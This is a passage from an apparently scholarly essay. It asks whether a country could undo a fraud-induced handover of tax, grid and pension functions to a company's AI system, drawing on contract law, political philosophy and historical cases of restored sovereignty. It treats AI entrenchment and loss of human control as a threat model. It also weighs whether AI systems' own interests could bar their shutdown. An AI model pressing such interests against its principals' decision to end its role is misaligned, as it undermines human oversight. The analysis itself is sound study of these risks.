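The AI system that holds the transferred power is part of the recipient, so it is not an outsider, but other AI systems might be. By year 6, thousands of newer ones could be hearing tax appeals or answering pensioners' questions, and none of them would have existed when the company lied. They are not legal persons, so they could not hold a right that barred rescission. They might still have moral claims, but it is unsettled whether any AI system has experiences or interests that count for its own sake.

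Suppose some of the AI systems have interests, and shutting them down would harm them. They took no part in the deceit, and it is hard to see why their interests should count for nothing just because a liar's contract brought them into existence. A judge who orders a family out of a house that the parents obtained by fraud can still consider where the children will live. The AI systems might even have given value through years of useful work.

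However, a company that wanted to make a handover permanent could create a million copies of its system and then argue that rescission would harm them. No human fraudster can produce dependants that fast. If the copies' interests could block rescission, the law would reward recipients for making as many copies as possible. This objection holds even if those interests are real.

An interest in continuing to exist is also different from an interest in collecting taxes, because the country could take back the work and keep the systems running on other tasks. Some of them might care about the work itself, but ministers often care about theirs and still have to leave when they lose an election. These interests would at most affect how the country ended the arrangement, and would not give the systems a right to go on governing.

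### Refusal or compensation

Tamblyn would remove this bar as well as the one on counter-restitution. If A sells B a painting because of a fraud and B sells it to an honest buyer, the buyer should keep it, but A should not have to deliver any more paintings to B.

English courts have done something similar outside contract. In *Bainbridge v Bainbridge* (2016), a father and son had put farmland into a trust after bad tax advice, and the trustees had sold two parcels of it to honest buyers. The judge set the transfers aside anyway. The buyers kept the land, and the farmers' claim moved to the new fields the trustees had bought with most of the proceeds.

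A similar approach would work for some of the outsiders in the invented example. Suppose the neighbour pays 200 million a year for its electricity and would have to pay 260 million elsewhere. It would lose 60 million a year, or 420 million over the seven years left on its contract in year 6. The operator should pay that, but even if the country chose to pay it to keep good relations, it would still have more than 2.5 billion of the 3 billion the operator owes it.

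Compensation suits the pensioners less well, because money paid next spring would come too late to buy food this winter. They need the payments to continue, and a court of equity could postpone the transfer until another system was ready to make them. Refusing rescission outright would also keep the payments going, but it would leave the pensioners dependent on a company that had lied about whether anyone could replace it.

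The best argument for refusing to undo a handover is that outsiders need to know whether it will last. If it might be undone years later, banks would lend less to the operator and neighbours would demand better terms. That is a stronger reason to compensate outsiders generously and predictably than to let them decide who governs a country. A legislature can also decide that some things are too important for the ordinary rule protecting outsiders. Ireland has since October 2025 restricted the protection of buyers under a voidable title for certain archaeological and historic objects, according to Revised Acts' *Sale of Goods Act 1893*.

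However, each new contract that relies on the handover adds to the compensation that may be owed, and if the operator is insolvent, the country may have to pay it. A poor country might then be unable to afford to reverse the handover, even if no outsider had a legal right to stop it.

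## Would the bars fall away if the handover were void?

The four bars limit a party's right to rescind, and a void contract needs no rescinding because it never had legal effect. If the handover in the invented example was void, parliament's renewal in year 5 could not have affirmed it, and the government had no need to hurry in year 6. Even an honest buyer of the control rooms would get no title, like Cundy, who had to pay for handkerchiefs that his seller had never owned.

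The argument that the handover was void would appeal to a country that has waited too long to rescind it. The country would need a ground other than a lie about whether officials could resume the work, since such a lie normally makes a contract voidable, not void. The most ambitious ground is that a people cannot give away its power to govern itself, however freely it agrees. Locke, Rousseau and Mill each argued for something like this.

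### Power that nobody has to give

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people cannot put themselves under someone else's absolute power. He reasons that nobody can give more power than they have, and that nobody has arbitrary power over their own life, which he thought belonged to God. An agreement to submit to absolute power therefore transfers nothing.

Locke did not think this ruled out every kind of service. He accepted that people in ancient Israel had sold themselves, but thought they had sold only their labour. The master had to let the servant go at a fixed time and could not kill him, and a servant who lost an eye or a tooth went free. Locke did not object to agreements that exchange limited power for obedience, because he did not consider them slavery.

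Locke used the same reasoning about legislatures. The people give a legislature authority "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so he concluded that it cannot pass its law-making power to anyone else. He also pointed out that William Barclay, a champion of absolute monarchy, had conceded that a king who subjects his kingdom to a foreign ruler loses his own power without giving the foreigner any right to it.

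In the invented example, the system decides whom to assess for tax, but parliament still writes the tax laws, so Locke's rule about legislatures does not apply. The rule would cover a contract that let the system set tax rates or decide who qualifies for benefits. His premise about arbitrary power might apply if no court or minister could review what the system did, particularly if it could cut off a household's heating in winter. Neither the rule nor the premise would apply if the country could dismiss the company at six months' notice.

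The rule about legislatures also restrains parliament more than it restrains the people. Locke thought the people could choose their form of government. He ended the book by saying that if they give a legislature power to continue for ever, they cannot take it back while that government lasts, unless those in authority forfeit it. A referendum that gave an AI system permanent but limited power would be harder to attack on his premises than a parliamentary vote to do the same.

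### What a people can promise

Rousseau's *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), disputes the Dutch jurist Grotius's claim that a people can give itself to a king just as a man can sell himself to a master. Rousseau replies that a slave at least gets his keep in exchange, whereas a king lives off his subjects. A people that gave itself away for nothing would have to be mad, he argues, and madness creates no right. Nor could it give away its children's liberty, so each generation would have to be free to accept or reject the government.

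The point about payment does not fit the invented example well, because the company gives the country a valuable service in exchange. The point about children is stronger, since it does not depend on how good the bargain was.

In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, Rousseau argues that a people can hand over power, the means of carrying out its decisions, but not the will that makes them. It can say that it wants what its ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, because it no longer has a will of its own.

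Rousseau has in mind a promise to do anything the other party may later decide. People often bind their future selves in more limited ways. Someone who takes out a mortgage, for example, has to keep paying even if they come to hate the house, but they have promised something definite. A five-year contract to run a power grid is much closer to the mortgage.

So the contract in the invented example is probably valid on Rousseau's view. In *The Social Contract* he describes government as a commission whose power the people can limit, change or take back whenever they like. In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government* he proposes regular assemblies that would vote separately on whether to keep the form of government and whether to keep the people running it. An AI system that held power on those terms would be an official like any other. A clause forbidding the country from ever leaving would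 be void, but the rest would be an ordinary contract for services.

Rousseau also accepts that a people can consent by silence, provided it is free to object. He warns that rulers can prevent objections and then treat the silence as support. The decemvirs of ancient Rome, elected for one year and kept for a second, tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet.

### Selling oneself

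In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that the reason for leaving people's choices alone is that freely choosing a way of life is some evidence that it suits them, or at least that they can bear it. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices. Since he cannot leave, his staying is no evidence that the life suits him. The usual reason for respecting a choice therefore does not apply, and Mill thought the law was right to treat the sale as void.

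Mill thought the reasoning applied much more widely. He doubted that any contract, except those about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw. He added that someone who encourages others to plan their lives around a promise owes them something. He thought this should have little effect on whether the law lets that person withdraw, but a large effect on whether withdrawing is right. On this view, a country that took back its grid would have to consider its neighbour's electricity, but the neighbour could not veto the decision.

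Of the three arguments, Mill's comes closest to the country's difficulty, because it depends on whether someone can actually leave. Mill was writing about people who harm only themselves, but that limit does not help the company, because a parliament that votes for a handover also gives away the freedom of everyone who opposed it. Mill thought people should have less liberty when they act for others.

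Mill's argument does not easily show that the contract was void when the government signed it, and a contract is void from the start or not at all. In year 0 the country still had its officials and could have withdrawn whenever it wanted. It lost that freedom gradually, as the officials left. Mill's argument is a better reason for refusing to enforce the contract later.

### Hobbes's answer

Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), was much readier to hold people to their agreements. Hobbes says that where there is no government, a man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it. He gets his life and the enemy gets the money, which is an exchange like any other. Likewise, a weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless some new danger arises.

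In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes extends this argument to government in general. People set up a ruler because they fear one another, or surrender to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear made promises void, nobody would owe obedience to any government.

Hobbes also did not think subjects could take the power back. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, he argues that subjects make their agreement with each other and not with the ruler, so the ruler has no agreement to break. If they claimed that he had broken one anyway, there would be no judge with authority over both sides to settle the dispute, and they would be back to fighting.

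Locke took the opposite view of threats, arguing that a robber who makes a householder seal a deed at dagger-point gets no title to the house, and that a conqueror gets no better title to a country. He extended this to fraud, treating someone who gets into a house by a trick and then keeps the owner out by force like someone who broke in. A company that lied its way into running the grid and then refused to leave would fit that description fairly well, though Locke was discussing people who have no court to appeal to.

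Hobbes is right that fear lies behind many political bargains, and a rule that voided them all would go too far. But the source of the fear matters more than he allows. An English court would probably find duress if the government handed over its tax system because the company had threatened to black out the capital. It would be unlikely to do so if the government was afraid of falling behind other countries, because the company would not have threatened it.

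Hobbes also supports the company less than he first appears to. He held that some powers, such as commanding the army and raising money, cannot be separated from sovereignty. If a ruler grants one of them away without expressly giving up sovereignty, the grant is void. *Of the Liberty of Subjects* explains that the ruler must have misunderstood what the grant would do. The invented contract doesn't say that the country is giving up its sovereignty, so the company would be at most a tax collector whom parliament could dismiss. Hobbes also thought that, even after an express surrender of sovereignty, people had to obey a ruler only as long as that ruler could protect them.

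### Treaties made under force

For centuries international law was close to Hobbes's view and required a defeated country to keep the peace treaty its conqueror dictated. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, rejects that view and treats coercion differently from deceit.

AALCO, an international law organisation of Asian and African states, reprints the two articles on coercion. Under article 51, consent obtained by threatening a country's representative is "without any legal effect". The usual example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, who signed his country over to German control in March 1939 after a night of threats in Berlin, including a threat to bomb Prague. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The Baltic states made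 a similar argument about their annexation by the Soviet Union in 1940.

Fraud has a weaker effect. Article 49 only allows a deceived state to invoke the fraud, so the treaty is in substance voidable. Under article 45 (English text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt, 1987), the state loses that right if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty is valid or its conduct shows that it has acquiesced. The same rule applies to error and the bribery of a representative, among other grounds, but not to coercion.

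The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, explained that it treated force differently because a state that has escaped coercion should be able to decide about the treaty as the other state's equal. If the coerced state wants to keep the arrangement, it can in effect make a new treaty.

Suppose the recipient in the invented example were a foreign government instead of a company, and the contract were a treaty. If that government had lied, the country would probably have lost its right to object through the renewal in year 5. If the foreign government had instead threatened an invasion, the renewal would have made no difference unless the country was by then free of the threat and had really agreed again.

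A threat to cut off the electricity would be harder to classify. At the conference that adopted the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted article 52 to cover economic and political pressure. They settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A country that gives in to such a threat from a supplier it cannot replace therefore has only a weak case under article 52.

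Under Article 69, each party to an invalid treaty can require the other to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed if they had not acted on the treaty. Acts performed in good faith before anyone challenged the treaty do not become unlawful just because it was invalid. The state responsible for the fraud or coercion cannot rely on either rule.

Pension payments that local officials had made in good faith would remain lawful, and the foreign government would have to help undo the rest "as far as possible". But that qualification raises the same difficulty about restoration that English judges faced over the phosphate from Sombrero.

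### Void acts that judges kept in force

Texas joined the United States in 1845 and tried to leave in 1861. It owned federal bonds from a boundary settlement. In January 1865, its Military Board agreed to sell some of them to two men, White and Chiles, for medicines and for tools used to prepare cotton. After the Civil War, Texas sued to get the bonds back.

In *Texas v White* (1869) the United States Supreme Court held that Texas's secession had been void. Taken literally, this might have wiped out everything the Texas legislature had done during the war, including laws that families relied on. Chief Justice Chase avoided that result by looking at what each act was for. Acts necessary to peace and good order were generally valid if a lawful government could have passed them. His examples were laws on marriage, inheritance, the transfer of property and compensation for injuries. Acts in support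 of the rebellion were void, including the sale of the bonds, so Texas recovered them.

The decision is a problem for the view that self-government cannot be given away. Chase held the secession void because Texas's entry into the Union was final, and only revolution or the consent of the other states could undo it. A recipient of power could cite that reasoning to argue that the handover was final too. The country could reply that Texans had joined a larger government in which they could vote, whereas nobody in the invented example votes for the company.

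The Manitoba Act of 1870, which had promised the Métis their land, also required the province to pass its laws in English and French. Starting in 1890, Manitoba passed them only in English for most of a century. In the *Manitoba Language Rights Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that all those English-only laws were invalid.

If the judges had stopped there, Manitoba would have had almost no valid laws passed since 1890. Courts, town councils, school boards and the legislature elected under the invalid laws would have lost their legal basis. The judges thought this would itself violate the constitution, because the rule of law requires a country to have laws. So they treated the invalid laws as in force for the minimum time the province needed to translate and re-enact them. They later set deadlines of 31 December 1988 for the main body of current laws and 31 December 1990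 for the rest. Rights that people had acquired under the old laws could survive even after those dates.

A court that found a handover void could do much the same. It could uphold past tax assessments and pension payments and let the AI system continue until a fixed date. The deadline is the most useful part, because without one a temporary arrangement could easily become permanent. But Manitoba still had a working legislature and could hire translators. A judge who gave the invented country three years would be relying on it to train thousands of officials by then. If it failed, the judge would have to choose between another extension and a blackout.

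Judges have sometimes refused to uphold void acts. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council in London held that Rhodesia's white minority government, which had illegally declared independence in 1965, could not lawfully detain a prisoner under its own emergency powers. The government ignored the ruling, and Rhodesian judges soon accepted its rule as lawful. It controlled the prisons and the police, and it stayed in power for more than a decade afterwards.

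### The invented example as a void contract

In the 1980s, English local councils made contracts they had no power to make. These were interest-rate swaps with banks, which were partly bets on whether rates would rise. The House of Lords held in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991) that the swaps were void for this reason. It made no difference how long a council had gone along with one.

The parties still had to settle up. In *Westdeutsche v Islington* (1996), a bank paid Islington council £2.5 million at the start of a swap and received about £1.35 million back. The council had to repay the difference of roughly £1.15 million, with interest. On this approach, the invented company would owe the country 3 billion, as it would on rescission.

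Voidness would affect the bar of affirmation most. The renewal in year 5 would not count against the country, because parliament would have had no more power to make the contract then than in year 0. Laches would not make a void contract valid either, although claims for money would still have time limits.

Voidness would also have disadvantages for the country. A void contract binds neither side, so the company could switch the system off as soon as a judge declared the contract void, and the country could not sue for breach. If the contract were voidable, only the country could choose to end it, and it could hold the company to the agreement while it trained new staff, provided it made clear that it still meant to rescind. A country that was content with the arrangement also could not make a void handover valid just by deciding to keep it.

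The fact that the handover was void would not bring back the officials who had gone. Locke thought that the descendants of a conquered people could throw off their rulers however much time had passed, but only "whenever they have a power to do it". He also thought it a mockery to tell people already in chains that they may free themselves, so he wanted them to be able to act before they were in chains.

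Mill described the practical difficulty in his account of the Russian empire. The Czar could send any official to Siberia, but he could not govern without his officials or against their will. Mill wrote that even a revolution changes little in such countries. Whoever takes charge gives orders to the same bureaucracy, because nobody else can do its work. A new government in the invented country would have to give its orders to the company's system for the same reason, even if every judge agreed that the contract had been void from the start.

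## Has political power been restored after its institutions were removed?

A few governments have tried to take back powers that others had exercised for decades. Four cases are useful to compare: the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union annexed; the Oneida and the Creek, two Native American nations; and the United Kingdom, which gave up control of its trade policy by treaty and later regained it.

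### The Baltic states

In June 1940 the Soviet Union forced Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to admit its troops. It then staged elections with only approved candidates and annexed all three countries in August. The Soviet Union recognised their independence in September 1991, 51 years later.

The three Baltic states believed they did not need permission to leave the Soviet Union because they had never lawfully joined it. They argued that the annexation was void because it was coerced, a principle that the Vienna Convention later applied to treaties, and that they were resuming an independence they had never lost in law.

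Some foreign governments helped preserve this claim. In July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting US secretary of state, condemned the takeover, and the United States refused to recognise the annexation for five decades. It had frozen Baltic assets before Moscow could claim them, and it let Baltic diplomats draw on the money to keep their missions open. Ernst Jaakson ran Estonia's consulate in New York from 1965 and became the restored state's ambassador in 1991. Sweden, by contrast, accepted the annexation and handed the Baltic gold it held to Moscow.

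Non-recognition made the return easier, because in 1991 many governments could resume relations with states they had never stopped recognising. But for most of those fifty years the policy had not loosened Moscow's control of the three countries. That control loosened when Soviet reforms allowed competitive elections in 1990, the new parliaments began to break away, and a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left the Soviet leadership too weak to stop them.

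The diplomats abroad could not have run three countries either. Most of the people who ran them came from the administrations of the Soviet republics, which had their own ministries, schools, courts and police. The new governments had to build armies, border guards and currencies, but they had staff who already knew how to pay pensions.

Of the three Baltic states, only Latvia brought its old constitution fully back into force, restoring the 1922 text in 1993. Lithuania revived its 1938 constitution on 11 March 1990, mainly to assert that the old state still existed, and suspended it the same day. Estonia adopted a new constitution in 1992. The last pre-war constitutions of Estonia and Lithuania came from authoritarian governments, so there was little reason to want them back.

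The hardest problem was what to do about the people who had arrived during Soviet rule. Between the mid-1930s and 1989, ethnic Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population to 52 per cent, and ethnic Estonians fell from 88 per cent of Estonia's to 62 per cent. Deportation, war and flight caused part of the fall, and migration from elsewhere in the Soviet Union caused much of the rest.

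Lithuania, which had far fewer settlers, offered citizenship to almost all permanent residents. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants. Most others had to apply and pass a language test, which left roughly three in ten residents of each country without citizenship in the early 1990s. They could generally stay but could not vote in national elections.

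Denying automatic citizenship to Soviet-era settlers and their descendants followed from the claim that the old state had never ended, but it was harsh on people who had been born in Riga or Tallinn and had played no part in the annexation. The governments replied that automatic citizenship would have let Soviet-era settlement determine who governed the restored states. Property caused a similar problem. Estonia returned confiscated houses to their former owners or heirs, but generally paid them compensation instead if a private person had since acquired the house in good faith.

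### The Oneida Nation

The Oneida Nation once held about six million acres in what is now New York State. In 1788 it gave up most of this land to the state and kept a reservation of about 300,000 acres. A federal law of 1790 barred sales of tribal land without federal approval, and a federal treaty of 1794 guaranteed the reservation. New York kept buying the land anyway. President Washington's administration objected in 1795, but later ones did not, and some federal agents encouraged the Oneidas to move west. By 1920 those who remained in New York held 32 acres.

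In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation of New York, the tribe's modern successor, bought several plots in the city of Sherrill at market prices. People outside the tribe had owned the plots since 1807. The tribe opened a petrol station, a convenience store and a textile business on them, and refused to pay the city's property tax. It argued that it held both the modern title and the old tribal one, and therefore governed the land again.

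The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 8–1 in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the tribe could not rekindle "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold".

She combined laches with two other doctrines, acquiescence and impossibility. Acquiescence comes from boundary disputes between American states. A state that lets its neighbour govern a strip of land for long enough loses the strip, even if the boundary was wrong from the start. Impossibility comes from a 1926 case in which the Court refused to return land to a Sioux tribe because the land had passed to "innumerable innocent purchasers".

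The tribe pointed out that it had paid for the land and was not evicting anybody. Ginsburg answered that a patchwork of state and tribal rule would burden local government and the neighbours, and that the tribe might next claim exemption from zoning. More than 99 per cent of the area's residents were not Native American, and the state had governed the area for two centuries.

The Oneidas did bring claims during that time, against the United States in 1951 and against two New York counties, for rent, in 1970. Federal judges at first dismissed the 1970 case, and the Supreme Court did not confirm until 1974 that federal courts could hear it. Ginsburg still counted the delay against the Oneidas, because for generations they had mainly sought money from the federal government and had not asked a court to restore their rule. That seems severe, given how unclear it was whether any federal court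 would have heard such a claim.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the decision belonged to Congress. Under the Court's precedents, only Congress could shrink a reservation or end its immunity from state taxes. The lower courts had found that the Oneida reservation still existed, and the majority did not decide whether they were right. The tribe could therefore legally have a reservation and still be unable to govern the land it owned there.

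Three months later the Second Circuit (2005), the federal appeals court for New York, applied the decision to another tribe in *Cayuga Indian Nation v Pataki*. A jury had awarded the Cayugas about $36.9 million for land they lost in the same period, covering its current value and 204 years of rent, and the trial judge had added about $211 million in interest. The Second Circuit reversed the whole $247.9 million award, with one judge dissenting in part. It held that laches barred the claim to possess the land and that the money depended on that claim.

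The same court later used similar reasoning to dismiss Oneida claims for money. The Oneida Indian Nation asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the dismissal contradicted an earlier decision allowing tribes to sue for damages. New York replied that the claims covered more than 250,000 acres and that the Sherrill decision barred them. The Supreme Court declined. The legal scholar Kathryn Fort objects that judges in these cases have in effect created title for private owners who had none. That is a fair criticism of *Cayuga* in particular, because paying the tribe would not have required anyone to move out or accept a new government.

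The Oneidas did get some land back under tribal rule through another process, which Ginsburg had recommended. Under federal law, the Secretary of the Interior can hold land in trust for a tribe, free of state and local taxes, after considering the effect on local government. In 2008 the Interior Department agreed to take about 13,000 acres into trust for the Oneidas, who reached a settlement with the state and the two counties in 2013.

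### The Creek reservation

In the 1830s the United States forced the Creek (Muscogee) Nation out of Georgia and Alabama. In exchange, it promised the tribe a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma, where the tribe could govern itself.

Congress began to dismantle that government in the 1890s and abolished the tribe's courts in 1898. A 1901 agreement divided the tribe's common land into individual plots, many of which later passed to settlers, and called for the tribal government to end by 1906. In 1906, Congress instead kept the government but limited its council to meeting 30 days a year and let the president replace its chief. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and began prosecuting tribal members in its own courts.

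The Creeks began rebuilding their government long before any judge ruled on the reservation. Congress let them adopt a new constitution in 1936, and the tribe restored its courts in 1982. By 2020 it had an elected chief and council, a police force, three hospitals, more than 2,000 employees and an annual budget of over $350 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) concerned Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation who was serving a sentence for sexual offences against a child. He argued that Oklahoma had no power to try him because he had committed the crimes on the Creek reservation, where only the federal government could prosecute a Native American for such offences.

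Five justices agreed with him. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress can end a reservation and that it must do so clearly. Congress had broken up the Creeks' land and weakened their government, but had never said the reservation was over. Selling plots to settlers did not end it, just as the federal government kept its sovereignty over the West when it gave farmers title to land there. Gorsuch wrote that Oklahoma's century of prosecutions did not end it either, because unlawful acts are "never enough to amend the law", however long they continue. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the majority relied solely on the text of treaties and statutes.

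Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court dissented. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had ended the reservation through a series of laws leading up to statehood, and that everyone had understood this at the time. Oklahoma immediately started prosecuting serious crimes by Native Americans, federal prosecutors stopped, and for a century nobody objected that the land was still a reservation. The Creek Nation itself had once told a federal appeals court that only a "checkerboard" of tribal territory remained.

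Roberts also warned about the consequences. The reservation covered three million acres and most of Tulsa. If four neighbouring tribes had the same claim, the total would be 19 million acres with 1.8 million residents, of whom only 10 to 15 per cent were Native American. Thousands of old convictions might be overturned, and witnesses would have died or forgotten what they saw.

His evidence about what people believed is strong. But if a shared belief could end a reservation, a state could gain territory if it ignored the law for long enough and nobody stopped it. The majority's view is harder to reconcile with *Sherrill*, where eight justices gave long practice great weight. The best explanation is that the Court was deciding whether to grant a particular remedy in *Sherrill* and whether a reservation existed in *McGirt*. Gorsuch left it to later cases to protect people who had relied on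 the old understanding, and named laches as one way to do so.

Later rulings have both extended and limited the decision. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest criminal court recognised the reservations of the four neighbouring tribes, as Roberts had predicted, but let convictions that were already final stand. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), five U.S. Supreme Court justices let the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native Americans on reservations, a power it shares with the federal government. The five included Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the Court after *McGirt*. The majority wrote that "Indian country is part of the State, not separate from the State", as quoted by E&E News.

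The state has also won on tax. Alicia Stroble, a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation, claimed exemption from state income tax. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against her six to three, holding that *McGirt* did not extend to civil cases, as the radio station KGOU (2025) reported. The dissenters argued that the state's own tax rule used the same definition of tribal territory as the criminal statute in *McGirt*, according to *The Oklahoma Bar Journal* (2026).

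The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). The refusal leaves the tax in place without deciding whether the state court was right. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact* puts the amount at stake at about $73 million a year from roughly 200,000 tribal members.

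Some limits are still in dispute. A federal appeals court was due to hear argument on 17 November about whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation, and about Creek authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

So *McGirt* restored less power than the size of the reservation suggests. It mostly prevented Oklahoma from prosecuting Native Americans there. Federal prosecutors took the most serious of those cases, and tribal courts took many of the others. Even that required a great deal of work. The caseload of the neighbouring Choctaw Nation's courts had grown by 1,000 per cent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

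### British trade policy

The United Kingdom is the closest of the four to the invented example, because it gave up a power deliberately and lost most of the specialists who knew how to use it. When it joined the European Economic Community in 1973, it agreed that the Community would set tariffs and negotiate trade agreements for all its members. In 2016 it voted to leave the European Union, and it resumed its own trade policy on 1 January 2021, 48 years after giving it up.

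The EU treaties had included a right to leave since 2009, so Britain did not have to prove deceit, coercion or any other ground for leaving. It had remained a member of the World Trade Organization in its own right, and it still had a customs service, a diplomatic service and a parliament that could pass tariff laws.

The British government was short of trade policy staff. The Department for International Trade, created in July 2016, started with about 45 and had more than 200 by early 2017 and several hundred within a few years. Its chief negotiation adviser, Crawford Falconer, was an experienced trade diplomat from New Zealand.

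In 2017 the head of the tax and customs authority told MPs that it might need 3,000 to 5,000 extra staff for customs. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported that customs declarations could rise from 55 million a year to 255 million. In 2020 the government accepted an industry estimate that private firms would need about 50,000 more customs agents to fill in the forms.

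By the end of 2020, Britain had agreed trade terms with more than 60 countries outside the EU, mostly by copying what the EU had already negotiated. Its first agreement written from scratch was with Australia. George Eustice, who had been environment secretary during the talks, told MPs in 2022 that it was not a very good deal for Britain, and partly blamed a deadline the government had set itself.

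The government also coped by not using all of its new powers at once. It postponed full checks on imports from the EU five times, and physical checks on many foods did not begin until April 2024, almost eight years after the referendum. By then it expected its border programmes to cost at least £4.7 billion. It could wait because lorries could still enter the country without the checks. A government that took back an electricity grid could not wait to hire engineers, because the grid would need them from the start.

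People had built their lives and businesses around EU membership, and their interests limited what Britain took back. Firms with suppliers across the Channel wanted import checks delayed. The most lasting limit is in Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU rules on goods to avoid border controls with the Republic of Ireland.

### The four cases compared

| | Baltic states | Oneida Nation | Creek Nation | United Kingdom |
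|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years elapsed | 51, from annexation to Soviet recognition | About 200, from losing the plots to the judgment | 113, from Oklahoma's statehood to the judgment | 48, from joining to resuming trade policy |
| Legal basis of the claim | The annexation was void | The 1794 treaty and the repurchase of the land | Treaties creating a reservation that Congress never ended | A right to leave in the EU treaties |
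| What had survived | Missions abroad, and working administrations at home | A recognised tribe, with 32 acres by 1920 | A weakened tribal government, which the tribe rebuilt from 1936 | A complete state with few trade specialists |
| What came back | Full independence | Nothing in *Sherrill*, but some land later through the trust process | Freedom from some state prosecutions | Control of tariffs and trade agreements, with exceptions for Northern Ireland |
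| Whose later interests limited it | Soviet-era settlers and honest buyers of property | Residents and local governments | Residents, and the state as tax collector | Cross-border businesses and people in Northern Ireland |

The length of the delay does not explain the results by itself. The Oneidas lost because of their delay, which was the longest, but the Creeks succeeded after more than a century. The number of later arrivals does not explain the results either, since Native Americans were a small minority on the Creek reservation too.

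The size of the request seems to matter more. McGirt won a dispute over which government could prosecute him, while Stroble and the Oneidas lost when they sought exemption from taxes that pay for local services. The Métis in Canada also won, having asked only for a declaration. Britain and the Baltic states recovered far more, but no court had to order it. The EU had agreed to an exit procedure in advance, and the Soviet Union was collapsing.

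In the three cases where substantial power was restored, an organised government was also already working. The Creeks had courts and police for decades before *McGirt*. The Baltic parliaments and ministries were in place before Moscow recognised independence, and Britain was a functioning state throughout. Having a working government was probably necessary but not enough, because the Oneidas had a tribal government too and still lost.

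The invented country is in a weaker position than any of these three. It needs about 48,000 more officials, roughly ten times the highest estimate for Britain's extra customs staff, and Britain was adding to a customs service that already worked.

The four cases in the table were chosen because they are well documented, so the three successes among them cannot establish how often power comes back. A people that lost its government, language and records might leave nobody to bring a claim, so its case would be unlikely to appear in a law report. Even the Oneidas, who lost, had survived as a nation long enough to sue. One vote also decided *McGirt*, and a differently composed Court might well have ruled against the Creeks.

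### The rulers were human

These cases differ from a handover to AI chiefly because human governments held the power throughout. The administrations in Moscow, Oklahoma City and Brussels were staffed by people who kept records that others could read. Baltic ministers could keep a Soviet-era tax inspector in her job, and British negotiators could copy an EU trade agreement and ask the officials who had drafted it what a clause meant. If an AI system had done the tax inspectors' work for decades, there might be no one with experience to keep on.

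Outsiders could also help. The United States protected the Baltic states' money and diplomats for half a century, a federal court could overrule Oklahoma, and Britain could hire a negotiator from New Zealand, which had never stopped negotiating for itself. One country that handed power to an AI system could still get similar help from other countries. If most countries had done the same, there might be few trained people to hire and few independent courts to appeal to.

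Restoring power in the Baltic states was harder in one respect, because the Soviet leaders wanted to keep it. Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991 while trying to stop Lithuania from leaving the Soviet Union. An AI system that reliably followed instructions would give up control on the day the government asked for it. However, the Baltic governments had people ready to take over when Soviet rule ended.

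## Who could take control back once the human institutions are gone?

Suppose that in year 6 a judge sets the contract aside and orders the company to give up the grid, the tax system and benefits payments, and the company does not appeal. The next morning its AI system is still running all three, because this work used to take 50,000 officials and only 2,000 remain. The country has regained the right to govern itself in these areas but lacks the capacity to do so.

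### What rescission needs in practice

Someone must be entitled to decide whether to take the power back. In the invented example, that is the government, which answers to parliament. If different departments had instead handed over power through hundreds of small delegations, it might be unclear who could take all of it back.

The two sides also need a forum that can settle whether the company lied and what each owes the other. The judges must be able to check the evidence, which would be hard if the only full records of the grid were in the company's system and nobody else could interpret them.

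The country then needs people who can do the work, the right records and equipment, and a means of enforcement. A court can fine a company, seize its property or jail its directors for contempt, but only if officers are willing to carry out the order and can reach the directors and property.

All of these can fail at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or information. In the invented country, the ministries, the police and the courts all depend on the company's system for electricity and money.

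Chin and colleagues explain that achieving a goal takes more than setting one. Whoever is in control has to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation have to work towards roughly the same goals. The judge's order provides none of this. Parliament could vote to raise pensions the next day, but without the company's system nobody could look up the pensioners, work out the new amounts or send the money.

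### Dismantled or replaced

A government that closes its tax offices without replacing them will notice the loss within months, when money runs short. Ministers then have every reason to reopen the offices, and no one else is already collecting the taxes.

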